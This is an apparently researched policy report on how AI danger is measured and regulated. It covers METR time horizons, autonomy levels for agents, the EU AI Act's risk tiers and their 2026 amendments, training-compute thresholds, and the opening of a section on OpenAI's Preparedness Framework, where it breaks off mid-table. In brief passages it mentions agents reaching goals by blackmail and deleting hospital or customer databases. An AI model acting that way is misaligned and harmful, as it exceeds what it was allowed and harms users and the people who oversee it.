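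The tasks also favour work that a computer can check. METR's update added some tasks that call for judgment, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse on these. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the results useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures OpenAI and Google published about their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

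A time horizon measures an agent's capability, regardless of what anyone allows it to do. It is based on how long tasks take people, and a model may finish a five-hour human task in minutes. A longer horizon probably means more danger where the harm takes sustained work, such as breaking into a hospital's network. But a person can delete a hospital's database in a few seconds, so an agent with a very short horizon and the right password could do it too.

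### Regulators and responsibility

Some car regulators, such as California's, attach duties to driving levels, but no regulator appears to do the same with numbered levels for AI agents. The EU AI Act defines an AI system partly by its "varying levels of autonomy" but doesn't say what the levels are. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), an analysis of how the Act deals with agents, focuses on problems that an autonomy level wouldn't show. Agents can be excellent at one task and fail badly at the next, and they can pursue the right goal by unacceptable means, such as blackmail.

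The levels have had more influence on voluntary rules. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), written for organisations that build their own agents, adopts Feng's five levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones. Anthropic argues that it is too early for governments to require specific forms of oversight, and that requiring people to approve every action would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic sells agents and would benefit from lighter rules, but the example in which the user approves everything by reflex suggests that it is right about approvals.

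Autonomy can still be dangerous. When a chatbot gives bad advice, a person usually has to act on it before anyone is hurt, but an agent can do the damage itself. Small errors also add up when nobody checks the work. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has only a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake, if the errors are independent. The Defense Science Board, though enthusiastic about autonomy, acknowledged that more autonomous military systems had brought new kinds of failure, including deaths from friendly fire. In the coding example, removing approvals raised the expected cost in both settings. Mitchell and colleagues' claim is well supported if it means that the same agent, with the same tools and the same job, becomes more dangerous as people supervise it less.

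Levels can also help settle who is responsible when something goes wrong. If an agent deletes a customer database, responsibility depends partly on whether the user was supposed to plan the work, approve the deletion or only read the logs afterwards. Levels are especially useful for business platforms, where one company supplies the tool for building agents, another configures the agent, and neither can see everything the other did.

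Feng and colleagues propose *autonomy certificates*. An outside body, such as a government institute or a non-profit, would test an agent and certify the highest level at which it may run with a given model, set of tools and environment. Adding a tool or moving the agent to a new environment could invalidate the certificate, and the developer would then have to apply again. In the coding example, the company would need a new certificate before connecting its agent to the live database. Few schemes for ranking AI systems include a way to respond when a system becomes more dangerous.

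The test Feng and colleagues suggest for assigning levels is less convincing. Assessors would first run the agent on a set of tasks without any help. If it succeeded often enough, it would be at Level 5. If it failed, they would add a little more human involvement each round until it passed, and the amount it needed would determine its level. This mixes autonomy with competence, which Feng and colleagues set out to keep apart. An agent built to run unattended that often fails could end up at a lower level than a competent one, even though its mistakes are the ones that most need a supervisor.

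## The risk tiers of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act attaches legal duties to its risk tiers. It sorts AI systems mainly by *intended purpose*, the use that a provider declares, and much less by ability or autonomy. (A provider is a company that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into use under its own name.) The same software can therefore fall into different tiers when companies sell it for different jobs.

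The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official guide to the law, draws the tiers as a pyramid with four levels:

- **Unacceptable risk.** The Act bans nine practices, such as social scoring and the use of emotion recognition in workplaces and schools.
- **High risk.** Companies may sell these systems, but they have to manage the risks, check the quality of the training data, keep records and make human oversight possible. Examples include software that sorts CVs or scores exams, and AI in robot-assisted surgery.
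- **Limited risk.** These systems carry transparency duties. The provider of a chatbot has to make sure people know they are dealing with a machine, and the provider of an image generator has to mark the images as artificial.
- **Minimal or no risk.** Everything else goes here, and the Act asks almost nothing of it.

A company that uses a banned practice can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For most other breaches, the maximum is €15 million or 3%. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, have separate rules and their own "systemic risk" class.

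### How a system gets its tier

The pyramid looks like a single scale, but nobody measures a system's risk and reads off the level. The provider works through a series of legal questions:

1. **Does the Act apply?** Article 3 defines an AI system, and Article 2 sets the scope. The Act covers systems sold in the EU wherever the provider is based, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the amended law, shows. It excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.
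2. **Does Article 5 ban it?** This is the list of nine practices.
3. **Is it a regulated product, or a safety component of one?** Annex I lists EU product laws, including those on medical devices, lifts and toys. Under Article 6(1), the system is high-risk if it falls under one of these laws and the law requires an outside body to check the product.
4. **Does it have a sensitive use?** Annex III lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democracy. Article 6(2) makes these high-risk.
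5. **Does an exemption apply?** Under Article 6(3), an Annex III system escapes the high-risk tier if it poses no significant risk because its role is minor. It might do a narrow procedural task, polish work that a person has finished, check past decisions for unusual patterns, or prepare material for someone else's assessment. A system that profiles people can never use this exemption.
6. **Does Article 50 apply?** Its transparency duties depend on what the system does, such as talking to people or generating images.

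The tiers can overlap because the last question applies regardless of the answers to the three before it. For example, a chatbot that interviews job applicants is high-risk and must also tell them it is a machine. An autonomous weapon built only for an army is among the most dangerous AI systems, but the scope question excludes it from every tier.

The provider usually classifies its own system, but it cannot declare any purpose it likes, because the Act defines the intended purpose by the instructions, technical documentation and sales material together. Tesla described its system one way to a Californian regulator and another way to customers. Under the Act, both descriptions would count towards the system's intended purpose.

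Providers have good reason to prefer a lower tier. The appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* cites a 2021 estimate that complying with the Act would cost a company with 50 employees €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year for one product. A provider that relies on the Article 6(3) exemption has to write down its reasons and register the system in an EU database. The authorities can ask to see those reasons, reclassify the system, and fine a provider that chose the wrong class to avoid the rules.

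### A CV screener and a coding agent

Suppose one company sells a tool that ranks job applicants by their CVs, and another sells a general coding agent that can also break into well-defended networks.

| Question | CV-screening tool | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Does the Act apply? | Yes, European employers use it | Yes, European programmers use it |
| Is it banned? | No, though a version that read applicants' emotions from video might be | No, none of the nine practices is hacking |
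| Is it a regulated product or safety component? | No | No |
| Does it have a sensitive use? | Yes, recruitment | No, the company sells it for programming |
| Does the exemption apply? | No, the tool profiles applicants | The question does not arise |
| Does it have transparency duties? | Yes, if it chats with applicants | Yes, unless users plainly know it is AI |
| **Tier** | **High risk** | **Limited or minimal risk** |

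The exemption is narrower than it may sound. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret Article 6. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, they treat a system that produces a specific recommendation or evaluation as doing more than preparatory work. Software that only converts CVs to a standard format could probably use the exemption, but software that scores them could not.

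The coding agent would stay out of the high-risk tier even if a power company bought it to defend its network. Annex III covers AI in critical infrastructure only when it is used as a safety component. According to Cuatrecasas, the draft guidelines limit safety components to systems that directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, and exclude those intended only for cybersecurity.

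The procedure leaves out facts that determine which of the two is more dangerous. A biased CV tool can unfairly reject thousands of people. The coding agent may do no harm if its safeguards hold, but if they fail, someone could use it to shut down a hospital. If the safeguards are weak and the agent has many users, its expected harm could easily exceed the CV tool's, and the tiers would then fail the tracking condition.

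The agent could still move up a tier if its purpose changed. If an employer started using it to rank job applicants, for example, Article 25 would treat the employer as the provider of a high-risk system. The original developer would have to help the employer comply, unless it had clearly ruled out such uses. An update that made the agent twice as good at hacking, however, would not change its tier.

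### How well people can apply the rules

In March 2023, while lawmakers were still negotiating the Act, appliedAI, a German initiative that helps companies adopt AI, tried out the draft rules on 106 systems. The systems came from a public library of business uses, such as marketing, purchasing and accounting. appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023) reports the results:

| Class | Systems | Share |
|---|---|---|
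| Possibly prohibited | 1 | 1% |
| High-risk | 19 | 18% |
| Low-risk | 44 | 42% |
| Unclear | 42 | 40% |

The share of high-risk systems could therefore be between 18% and 58%, depending on how the unclear cases are classified. The Commission had estimated in 2021 that 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk. Employees of the EU institutions thought most of the unclear systems could fall into the lower-risk class, while appliedAI expected cautious companies to classify them as high-risk.

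Much of the confusion came from a few terms, above all "safety component". One example was a smartphone app that predicts when a lift will need maintenance. The app isn't part of the lift, but someone could get hurt if it misses a fault. Changes between drafts also affected the ratings. The researchers rated a system that detects cyberattacks on an energy organisation as high-risk under the Commission's draft, but noted that the same system would not be high-risk under the later text from the Council, which represents the member states.

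A system's department strongly predicted its risk class. Nine of the ten human resources systems were high-risk, and 13 of the 14 marketing and sales systems were low-risk. This is to be expected when rules classify systems by purpose, and it gives little information about how capable the systems were.

The 2023 figures are now mainly of historical interest. The drafts did not yet have the Article 6(3) exemption in its final form, and the appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risk Classification Database*, which publishes the cases, notes that the analysis ignored the exemption. The risk class of some systems was also unclear only because their public descriptions left out details that a provider would know.

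The institute's 2026 study used the final Act and a much larger sample of 628 German AI startups with 2,451 uses of AI. The researchers had a language model collect descriptions of the uses from the web. Five models then classified each use, and the researchers took the most common answer, or the lower risk class in a tie. Two people reviewed the result. They could not classify 69 startups, which left 559. Of these, 142 (25.4%) were high-risk, 147 (26.3%) had only transparency duties and 270 (48.3%) were low-risk. None had a prohibited use.

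The appliedAI Institute for Europe concludes that the Commission's estimate of 5% to 15% does not hold for German AI startups. But the two figures count different things. The Commission was estimating a share of applications, while the institute counted a startup as high-risk if even one of its uses was. The startups had 3.9 uses each on average. If every use had the same independent chance *p* of being high-risk, the share of startups with at least one high-risk use would be about:

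share of startups = 1 − (1 − *p*)^3.9

With *p* at 7%, the share is about 25%. The study's result could therefore arise if only 7% of uses were high-risk, which is well within the Commission's range. The real figure is probably higher, because one startup's uses tend to resemble each other, but the result doesn't show that the Commission was wrong.

The reviewers agreed with the models on 501 of the 559 startups, or 89.6%. In nearly all the other cases, they lowered the risk rating. The models had rated 197 startups, or 35% of the sample, as high-risk. The reviewers moved 49 of these to low-risk and six to transparency duties, and they moved none up to high-risk. They saw the models' answers before giving their own, which may have raised the agreement. The study left out the Article 6(3) exemption for lack of guidance, so the true share of high-risk startups may be lower than 25.4%.

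Small details could decide a system's risk class. Software that plans shifts from the expected number of customers might be low-risk, but it could become high-risk if it used employees' characteristics. Software that predicts when factory machines will need repair may be low-risk, but the same method may be high-risk for wind turbines, which can count as critical infrastructure.

Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025), in *Self-Service or Not?*, studied how people classify systems they work on. They built a web tool that turns the Act into a series of questions and tested it with 78 employees of a company with more than 100,000. They watched 11 people use it, each on a real project, and asked them about problems. The other 67 used it alone while the software logged their clicks.

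The participants struggled with the term "safety component", as the appliedAI researchers had. They also found it hard to tell whether any of the 20 product laws in Annex I required an outside check of their product, which takes detailed knowledge of each law. Of the 67 who worked alone, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions, and nine of them named this question. After the observed sessions, only half of those who answered felt confident about using the tool without help.

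When the tool asked about banned practices, several people also mistakenly considered how someone might misuse their system, although the question was about its intended use. This often led them to the wrong class under the Act. The Act's idea of risk is unusual in this respect, because anyone who wants to know how dangerous a system is has to think about misuse.

Schnitzer and colleagues show where people make mistakes in choosing a tier, but do not report how often. All their participants worked for one company, and the appliedAI studies covered business software and German startups, so none of these samples can show what share of all AI systems in Europe is high-risk. The studies also contain no data on harm, so they cannot show whether systems in the high-risk tier hurt more people than those in lower tiers.

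The label does seem to influence companies. Before the Act was final, software sellers told appliedAI that customers were very reluctant to use AI that might turn out to be high-risk. appliedAI also suggested that companies might focus on systems with high strategic value and a low risk class. appliedAI wanted clearer and lighter rules, but its reports are consistent with the costs involved. Investors had not shown the same reluctance. High-risk startups in the 2026 study had raised €7.2 million on average, compared with €5.7 million for low-risk ones. But the funding data dates from July 2024, the month before the Act came into force, so investors had had little time to react.

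### The amendments of 2026

On 8 July 2026 the EU adopted the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amends the Act. It came into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. It mainly postponed the high-risk tier.

| Rules | Original start | Start now |
|---|---|---|
| First eight bans | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
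| Transparency duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged, except that generators already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to mark their output |
| Ban on AI for sexual images of real people without consent, and for child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk products in Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

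As of December 2026, no high-risk duties apply to the CV tool or any other AI system. Lawmakers gave late technical standards as one reason for the delay. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, says that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They had published only one of the standards by October 2026.

A provider that lawfully sells the first copy of a high-risk system before the new deadline can keep selling the same model after the deadline without meeting the high-risk requirements, until it significantly changes the design. A CV tool that reaches the market in November 2027 could therefore gain millions of users without complying, while an identical tool launched two months later would have to comply from the start.

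The amendments kept the Article 6(3) exemption. The Commission had proposed ending registration for systems that use it, but the Parliament and the Council kept registration and only reduced the information required. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes registration as relaxed. The public database lets outsiders see who has used the exemption. Without registration, they might never learn that a company had, for example, decided its own recruitment software was harmless.

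The new text also narrows the definition of "safety component", the term that had confused people in the studies. A component now has a safety function only if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems used only for convenience, efficiency or other purposes unrelated to safety don't count. But the definition still includes any component whose failure would endanger health and safety, whatever the provider says it is for, so it should cover the lift app if a missed fault could injure someone.

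The Act's high-risk rules no longer apply directly to machinery. The Commission now has to write equivalent requirements into the separate EU law on machines, and they should apply by 2 August 2028. Industrial robots may end up subject to much the same requirements as before, but under a different law.

The guidelines on high-risk classification are also late. The Act required them by February 2026, but the Commission did not publish a draft until 19 May. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, the Commission extended the consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year. None appears to have come out by early December. The final guidelines will not be binding, but regulators will probably start from them, and a company that departs from them will need good reasons.

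### Whether the tiers miss the worst dangers

Critics of the tiers can point out that a coding agent able to disable a hospital may be placed near the lowest tier, "minimal or no risk", because its provider sells it for ordinary programming. People who plan to misuse the agent will ignore its declared purpose. The agent can also become more dangerous as it gains abilities, tools and users, without changing tier.

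Defenders can reply that the tiers are meant to protect people's safety and rights in particular situations, and that a system needs very little intelligence to endanger them. A crude program that marks down applicants from poor neighbourhoods would rank near the bottom of any capability scale, yet it could keep thousands of people from getting a job. The European Commission points out that people often cannot find out why an AI system made a decision, which makes it hard for rejected applicants to know whether they were treated unfairly. The Act's data, record-keeping and human oversight duties for high-risk systems address this problem, but they would do little to stop a hacker.

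Classifying systems by purpose is also practical, because a company knows what a product is for before selling it but may discover some of a model's abilities only after release. The tiers are only part of the Act, which, according to the European Parliament, regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. The model inside the coding agent may therefore have to meet safety requirements even though the agent is in a low tier.

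This is a good defence of the Act but a weaker defence of the labels on the pyramid. Someone who reads "minimal or no risk" has no reason to suspect that another chapter deals with the danger. "High risk" can also mislead, since it covers exam-marking software that could never kill anyone. Tier names such as "regulated uses" and "uses with a duty to inform" would describe the law more accurately, and nobody would mistake them for a ranking of danger.

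Lawmakers can also write capability into a tier, as they did in the ban that began on 2 December 2026. The ban covers AI made to produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. It also covers a system intended for something else if its design or capabilities make such images a foreseeable and reproducible result and it lacks adequate safeguards to prevent them. A provider must respond when users find a way around its safeguards.

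Under this test, a general image generator can become illegal even if its declared purpose stays the same, for instance if the provider removes a filter. This rule follows the danger more closely than any of the Act's other tier rules. A similar rule for hacking would depend on whether a coding agent could foreseeably break into networks and whether its safeguards were good enough. It would be harder to write, because security professionals need to break into networks to test them, while hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to make the banned images.

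### Tiers in other countries' laws

Several other countries have drafted laws on risky uses of AI, with mixed success. Most borrowed the idea of a high-risk tier from the EU AI Act, but not its full set of tiers.

South Korea went furthest among the larger economies. Its AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 and sets special duties for "high-impact" AI in areas such as health care, energy, hiring and lending. Unlike Europe's law, it has no list of banned practices, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Vietnam passed an AI law in December 2025 that sorts systems into high, medium and low risk. It took effect in March 2026 and, as in Europe, providers classify their own systems.

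Brazil's bill is closer to the EU Act: it bans systems that pose "excessive risk" and has a high-risk class below them. The Senate passed it in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies. Canada's government proposed duties for "high-impact" systems in 2022, but the bill died in January 2025 when the prime minister suspended Parliament.

In the United States, Colorado passed a law in 2024 on high-risk systems that help make important decisions about people, such as whether they get a job or a loan. Legislators postponed it the following year, before any of its requirements took effect. Virginia's legislature passed a similar bill, but the governor vetoed it in March 2025, arguing that it would burden the AI industry and drive away jobs.

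These laws and bills would generally treat the CV tool as serious and usually leave the coding agent out of their high-risk classes. The countries that copied Europe's approach also copied its focus on use, so a dangerous capability with no listed use tends to fall outside their top tiers too.

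## Training compute as a legal threshold for danger

The AI Act's tiers may leave a coding agent near the bottom, but the model inside it can fall under stricter rules, depending first on how much arithmetic the developer used to train it. The unit is the *FLOP*, or floating-point operation, a single step of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. The EU's threshold is 10^25 FLOPs, a one followed by 25 zeros.

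Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, explain why regulators chose this measure. A developer can easily calculate training compute and can estimate it before training starts, because a run that costs millions of dollars needs planning, whereas ability can be tested only once there is a model. The company that supplies the chips can check the figure without seeing the model or its data. Compute is also expensive, so a high threshold exempts universities and small firms.

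The connection between compute and danger comes from *scaling laws*, patterns researchers found in past training runs. Models trained with more compute predict text better, better prediction tends to bring greater ability, and more capable models can do more harm. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that each link is loose. If the links formed a simple chain and each had a correlation of 0.8, the correlation between compute and risk would be only about 0.5 (0.8³).

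### The thresholds and their consequences

| Rule | Threshold | What a developer above it must do | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure | Duties began in August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Publish a report with each release and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days | In force since 1 January 2026 |
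| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Much the same, but report incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Tell the federal government about training plans, security and safety tests | Issued in October 2023, revoked in January 2025 |

The European Commission's *Article 51*, an online copy of the law with the July 2026 amendments, still sets the threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations of training compute. The law presumes that a general-purpose model above this threshold has "high impact capabilities", which puts it in a class "with systemic risk". The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists the extra duties for this class. Providers of all general-purpose models, including those below the threshold, have to document their models, respect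 copyright and summarise the training data.

California adds a revenue test. According to the law's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), only developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework. A developer with less revenue that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations still has to publish a shorter report and tell the state about critical incidents.

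Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the version of New York's law signed on 27 March 2026 dropped both a ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm and a requirement for yearly outside audits. The maximum penalty is now $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, compared with $1 million for any violation in California.

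### Two models on opposite sides of the European threshold

Developers can estimate training compute with a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and *tokens* are the words or pieces of words it learns from. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Meta's Llama 3 family includes a model on each side of the European threshold:

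| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | No |

The European presumption applies only to the larger model, and it doesn't depend on any test of whether either model can break into computers or help make weapons. Training the smaller model on 24 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion would have put it above the threshold too, whatever the extra text contained.

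A test of ability might not have distinguished the two models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, uses scores on standard tests to estimate the training compute of models whose developers don't disclose it. When it tried the method on models whose compute it knew, it put the smaller model, with 70 billion parameters, at 2.0 × 10^25, twice the threshold above which Europe presumes a model to be a systemic risk. Epoch's estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so outsiders often cannot tell which side of the threshold a model is on unless the developer discloses the compute.

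Heim and Koessler argue that compute is hard to game because a developer who uses less of it gets a weaker model. This is true of large cuts, but a developer planning to use 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP could stop training 3% early, stay under a 10^25 threshold, and lose almost no capability.

### Why dangerous models can fall below the threshold

Developers keep getting more ability from the same amount of compute by improving their methods and data. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* summarises a September 2026 study of five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, which found that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) had estimated a fall of 5- to 10-fold a year, partly because of better algorithms.

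These figures are about money, so they don't directly show how fast the compute needed for training is falling. Cheaper chips explain some of the decline but probably not most of it, since Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that chip performance per dollar has risen only 49% a year. If, for illustration, the training compute needed for a given ability fell threefold a year, a developer could match Llama 3.1 405B with less than 10^25 FLOP after about 15 months, and the presumption would not apply to the new model.

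Some of these more efficient models are small enough to run at home. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* found that the best open models that run on a single consumer graphics card trail frontier models by a year or less. A model with 30 billion parameters, which fits on such a card when compressed, would need about 56 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 floating-point operations. With its safeguards removed, such a model can be more dangerous than a larger one whose use its developer monitors.

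In *distillation*, a developer trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that this can produce models of comparable ability with much less compute, potentially below the legal thresholds. For example, a hypothetical student with 30 billion parameters that learns from 10 trillion tokens takes 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. That is less than a fifth of the European threshold and less than a fiftieth of the American one, however powerful the teacher was.

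New York's original law covered models distilled from a frontier model, but the 2026 amendments removed that provision, and California's law never had one. Both states count the compute used for a model's original training and any later changes to it, which doesn't obviously include the compute used to train a separate model it was distilled from.

European law goes further, since a recital in the AI Act says that the total should include compute used to generate artificial training data. If a teacher model with 500 billion parameters wrote one trillion of the student's training tokens, at about two operations per parameter per token, this would add 10^24 FLOP and bring the student's total to 2.8 × 10^24, still far below the threshold. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that a smaller variant still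 counts as a general-purpose model if the larger one it came from did. This helps when a company shrinks its own model, but is harder to apply when a company distils a competitor's model through an online service, because the company may not know how much compute the competitor used.

Training compute doesn't include the computation a model does when it answers a question, so a user can make a model far more dangerous without training it further. *Reasoning models* write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering, and users can also have a model try many times and keep the best result. Suppose a model writes a working attack on a computer in 2% of attempts. If the attempts are independent and a program can check them, a user who has the model make 100 attempts has a 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%, chance of finding at least one that works.

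Reasoning models have sped up progress. Since the first ones appeared in September 2024, the best score on Epoch's index of AI capabilities has risen 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Developers also train reasoning models differently, so extra computation during use doesn't explain the whole difference.

Epoch believes that OpenAI's small reasoning models, such as o4-mini from 2025, probably took less than 10^25 FLOP to train. Inflection-2, a chatbot model from 2023, officially passed that figure. o4-mini is much better at mathematics and programming, but if each model is classified by its own training compute, Inflection-2 is probably in the higher class.

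**Small biological models.** Some models predict protein structures or design biological sequences. Heim and Koessler cite a 2024 estimate that these specialised tools need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models. The revoked American order set a separate threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, and one model had probably reached it by July 2024. Epoch later searched for models above 10^25 and found none in biology.

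Under current law, the EU's systemic-risk class includes only general-purpose models, and the California and New York laws cover only models trained on broad data and designed for general use. A model built solely to design viruses could therefore fall outside all three laws, no matter how much compute was used to train it, even though both state laws list help with biological weapons among the catastrophic risks they are meant to prevent.

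Restoring the lower threshold might not work well. Heim and Koessler are unsure that the lower threshold made sense, because researchers know little about how compute affects the abilities of biological tools. Data quality matters more for these tools than for general models. So many laboratories can afford 10^23 FLOP that regulators might struggle to oversee them all.

### Why more and more models pass the threshold

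A fixed threshold also becomes too broad as chips get cheaper and companies buy more of them. In 2024 Heim and Koessler estimated, on optimistic assumptions, that the computing for a 10^25 FLOP training run cost about $7 million. If rental prices have since fallen as fast as chip performance per dollar has risen, the same computing now costs about $3 million.

| Date | Models above 10^25 | Models above 10^26 |
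|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | A few | None officially reported |
| April 2025 | About 30 | 2 |
| End of 2028, forecast | 165 (likely range 103 to 306) | 81 (likely range 45 to 148) |

The figures for 2025 and 2028 come from Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025). They assumed that total computing for AI would grow about fourfold a year and that 30% to 40% of it would go to training models for release. They then divided this share among large and small models as it was divided from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, about 90% of training compute went into models within a factor of ten of the largest.

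The number of regulated models could differ a lot from the forecast. Some Chinese models may never reach the European market, and the rules may not cover video generators, which would lower the number. But the forecast's database includes only notable models, so it misses some. Epoch's own list, from around mid-2025, had 33 models above 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that might have been. That count is almost certainly higher now.

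Some of these models are classified correctly, since a model can be dangerous even if a hundred others are equally dangerous. But the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says the threshold was meant to capture the most advanced models, and it captures a different group as the frontier moves. Epoch reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a threshold set at the frontier is only a twenty-fifth of frontier compute two years later.

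Regulators therefore have reason to lower the threshold, because more efficient training means the same danger now takes less compute, and reason to raise it, because a growing number of harmless or outdated models exceed it. Any single number will miss some dangerous models or include some safe ones, and moving it reduces one error but increases the other.

### Hooker's criticism and the defence of a first filter

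Sara Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) argued that the thresholds would probably fail to reduce risk. She pointed out that no government had justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26. Researchers had a poor record of predicting which abilities would appear at which scale, so she doubted that anyone could choose the number well. The laws were also too vague about what to count, which left gaps for companies to exploit.

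Hooker supported her case with small models that beat much larger ones, such as Llama 3 8B, which easily outperformed Falcon 180B, a model with more than 20 times as many parameters. The parameter counts exaggerate the difference in training compute, which also depends on the amount of training text, because Meta trained Llama 3 8B on far more text. By the rule of thumb, Llama 3 8B took 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP to train, and Falcon 180B, with 3.5 trillion tokens, took 3.8 × 10^24. The better model still used only about a fifth of the compute, which supports her main point.

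She also noted that models far below the thresholds produce toxic text and leak private data. Heim and Koessler agree that such harms don't depend on a large training run, and say laws should deal with them separately, as the AI Act partly does. They defend compute only as a first filter for large-scale dangers, with later tests used to determine which safeguards a model needs. EU law on online platforms uses a similar filter, imposing special duties on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

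When training compute is used only as a first filter, later tests can clear harmless models that exceed the threshold. This answers the complaint that compute is a poor measure of danger. It doesn't help with dangerous models below the threshold, which nobody is required to examine as closely. A first filter should therefore miss very few dangerous models, even if it flags too many harmless ones.

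Some of Heim and Koessler's reasoning has also become outdated. They recommended counting only the main training run, because later training usually took about 1% as much compute. They expected later improvements to be gradual and unlikely to let a model skip several generations. Epoch's figures on reasoning models suggest that those improvements mattered more than Heim and Koessler expected. California and New York rejected their advice and count fine-tuning and *reinforcement learning*, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. A developer that spends 9 × 10^25 FLOP on the main run and another 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning therefore passes the American threshold.

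A threshold that counts later training still misses small changes with large effects. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original compute. A developer could use that much to teach a model to hack, and the model's legal class would stay the same unless it was already very close to the threshold.

Hooker proposed a moving threshold, set at a percentile of the models released each year, together with an index that combines several measures. Kumar and Manning forecast that a threshold covering every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run so far would capture a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. Regulators could plan for that number, which is one advantage of moving the threshold.

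But a moving threshold makes it harder for developers to know their duties in advance, because these depend on what competitors train. It can also release a model from regulation just because others have become bigger, even if the model can still help someone make a pathogen. Hooker's index would avoid some of these problems by including tests of ability, but it would lose the main advantage of compute, which is that developers can estimate it before training.

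### Exceptions to the number

The European threshold creates a presumption that a provider can challenge. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider can argue at the same time that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. Technology's Legal Edge reports that under the guidelines this argument must rest on the model's capabilities. If the Commission is not convinced, the model remains classified as posing systemic risk.

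The Commission can also designate a model that is below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. It considers the model's size, training data and number of users, among other criteria. The Commission says in its answers to common questions that autonomy and tool use can be decisive for models that power AI agents. These criteria cover how a model is used as well as what it can do, so a model that gained 100 million users and access to banking software could move into the higher class without any more training.

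The Commission has prepared for such decisions. Its research centre recruited experts who wrote six reports on classifying models, including one on compute thresholds (European Commission, 2025). The Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. As of early December 2026, however, it does not appear to have announced designating any model below the threshold or exempting any above it.

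The laws in California and New York give officials no comparable power over a single model. California's Department of Technology must send the legislature any recommended changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The amending bill from the New York State Senate (2026) requires the regulator to include any recommended changes to the law in yearly reports from 2028. When California's lawmakers passed SB 53, they acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risks in the future, and that the state may then need another law.

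## OpenAI's danger ratings and the first Critical classification

Training compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do. OpenAI bases its danger ratings on tests of particular dangerous abilities, under a policy called the Preparedness Framework. It introduced the policy in December 2023 and keeps it separate from its five stages of progress. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers only severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.

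The framework tracks three categories of ability. An ability belongs on the list if OpenAI can measure it and if it offers a plausible new route to severe harm that would be immediate or beyond repair. Each category has two capability thresholds:

| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
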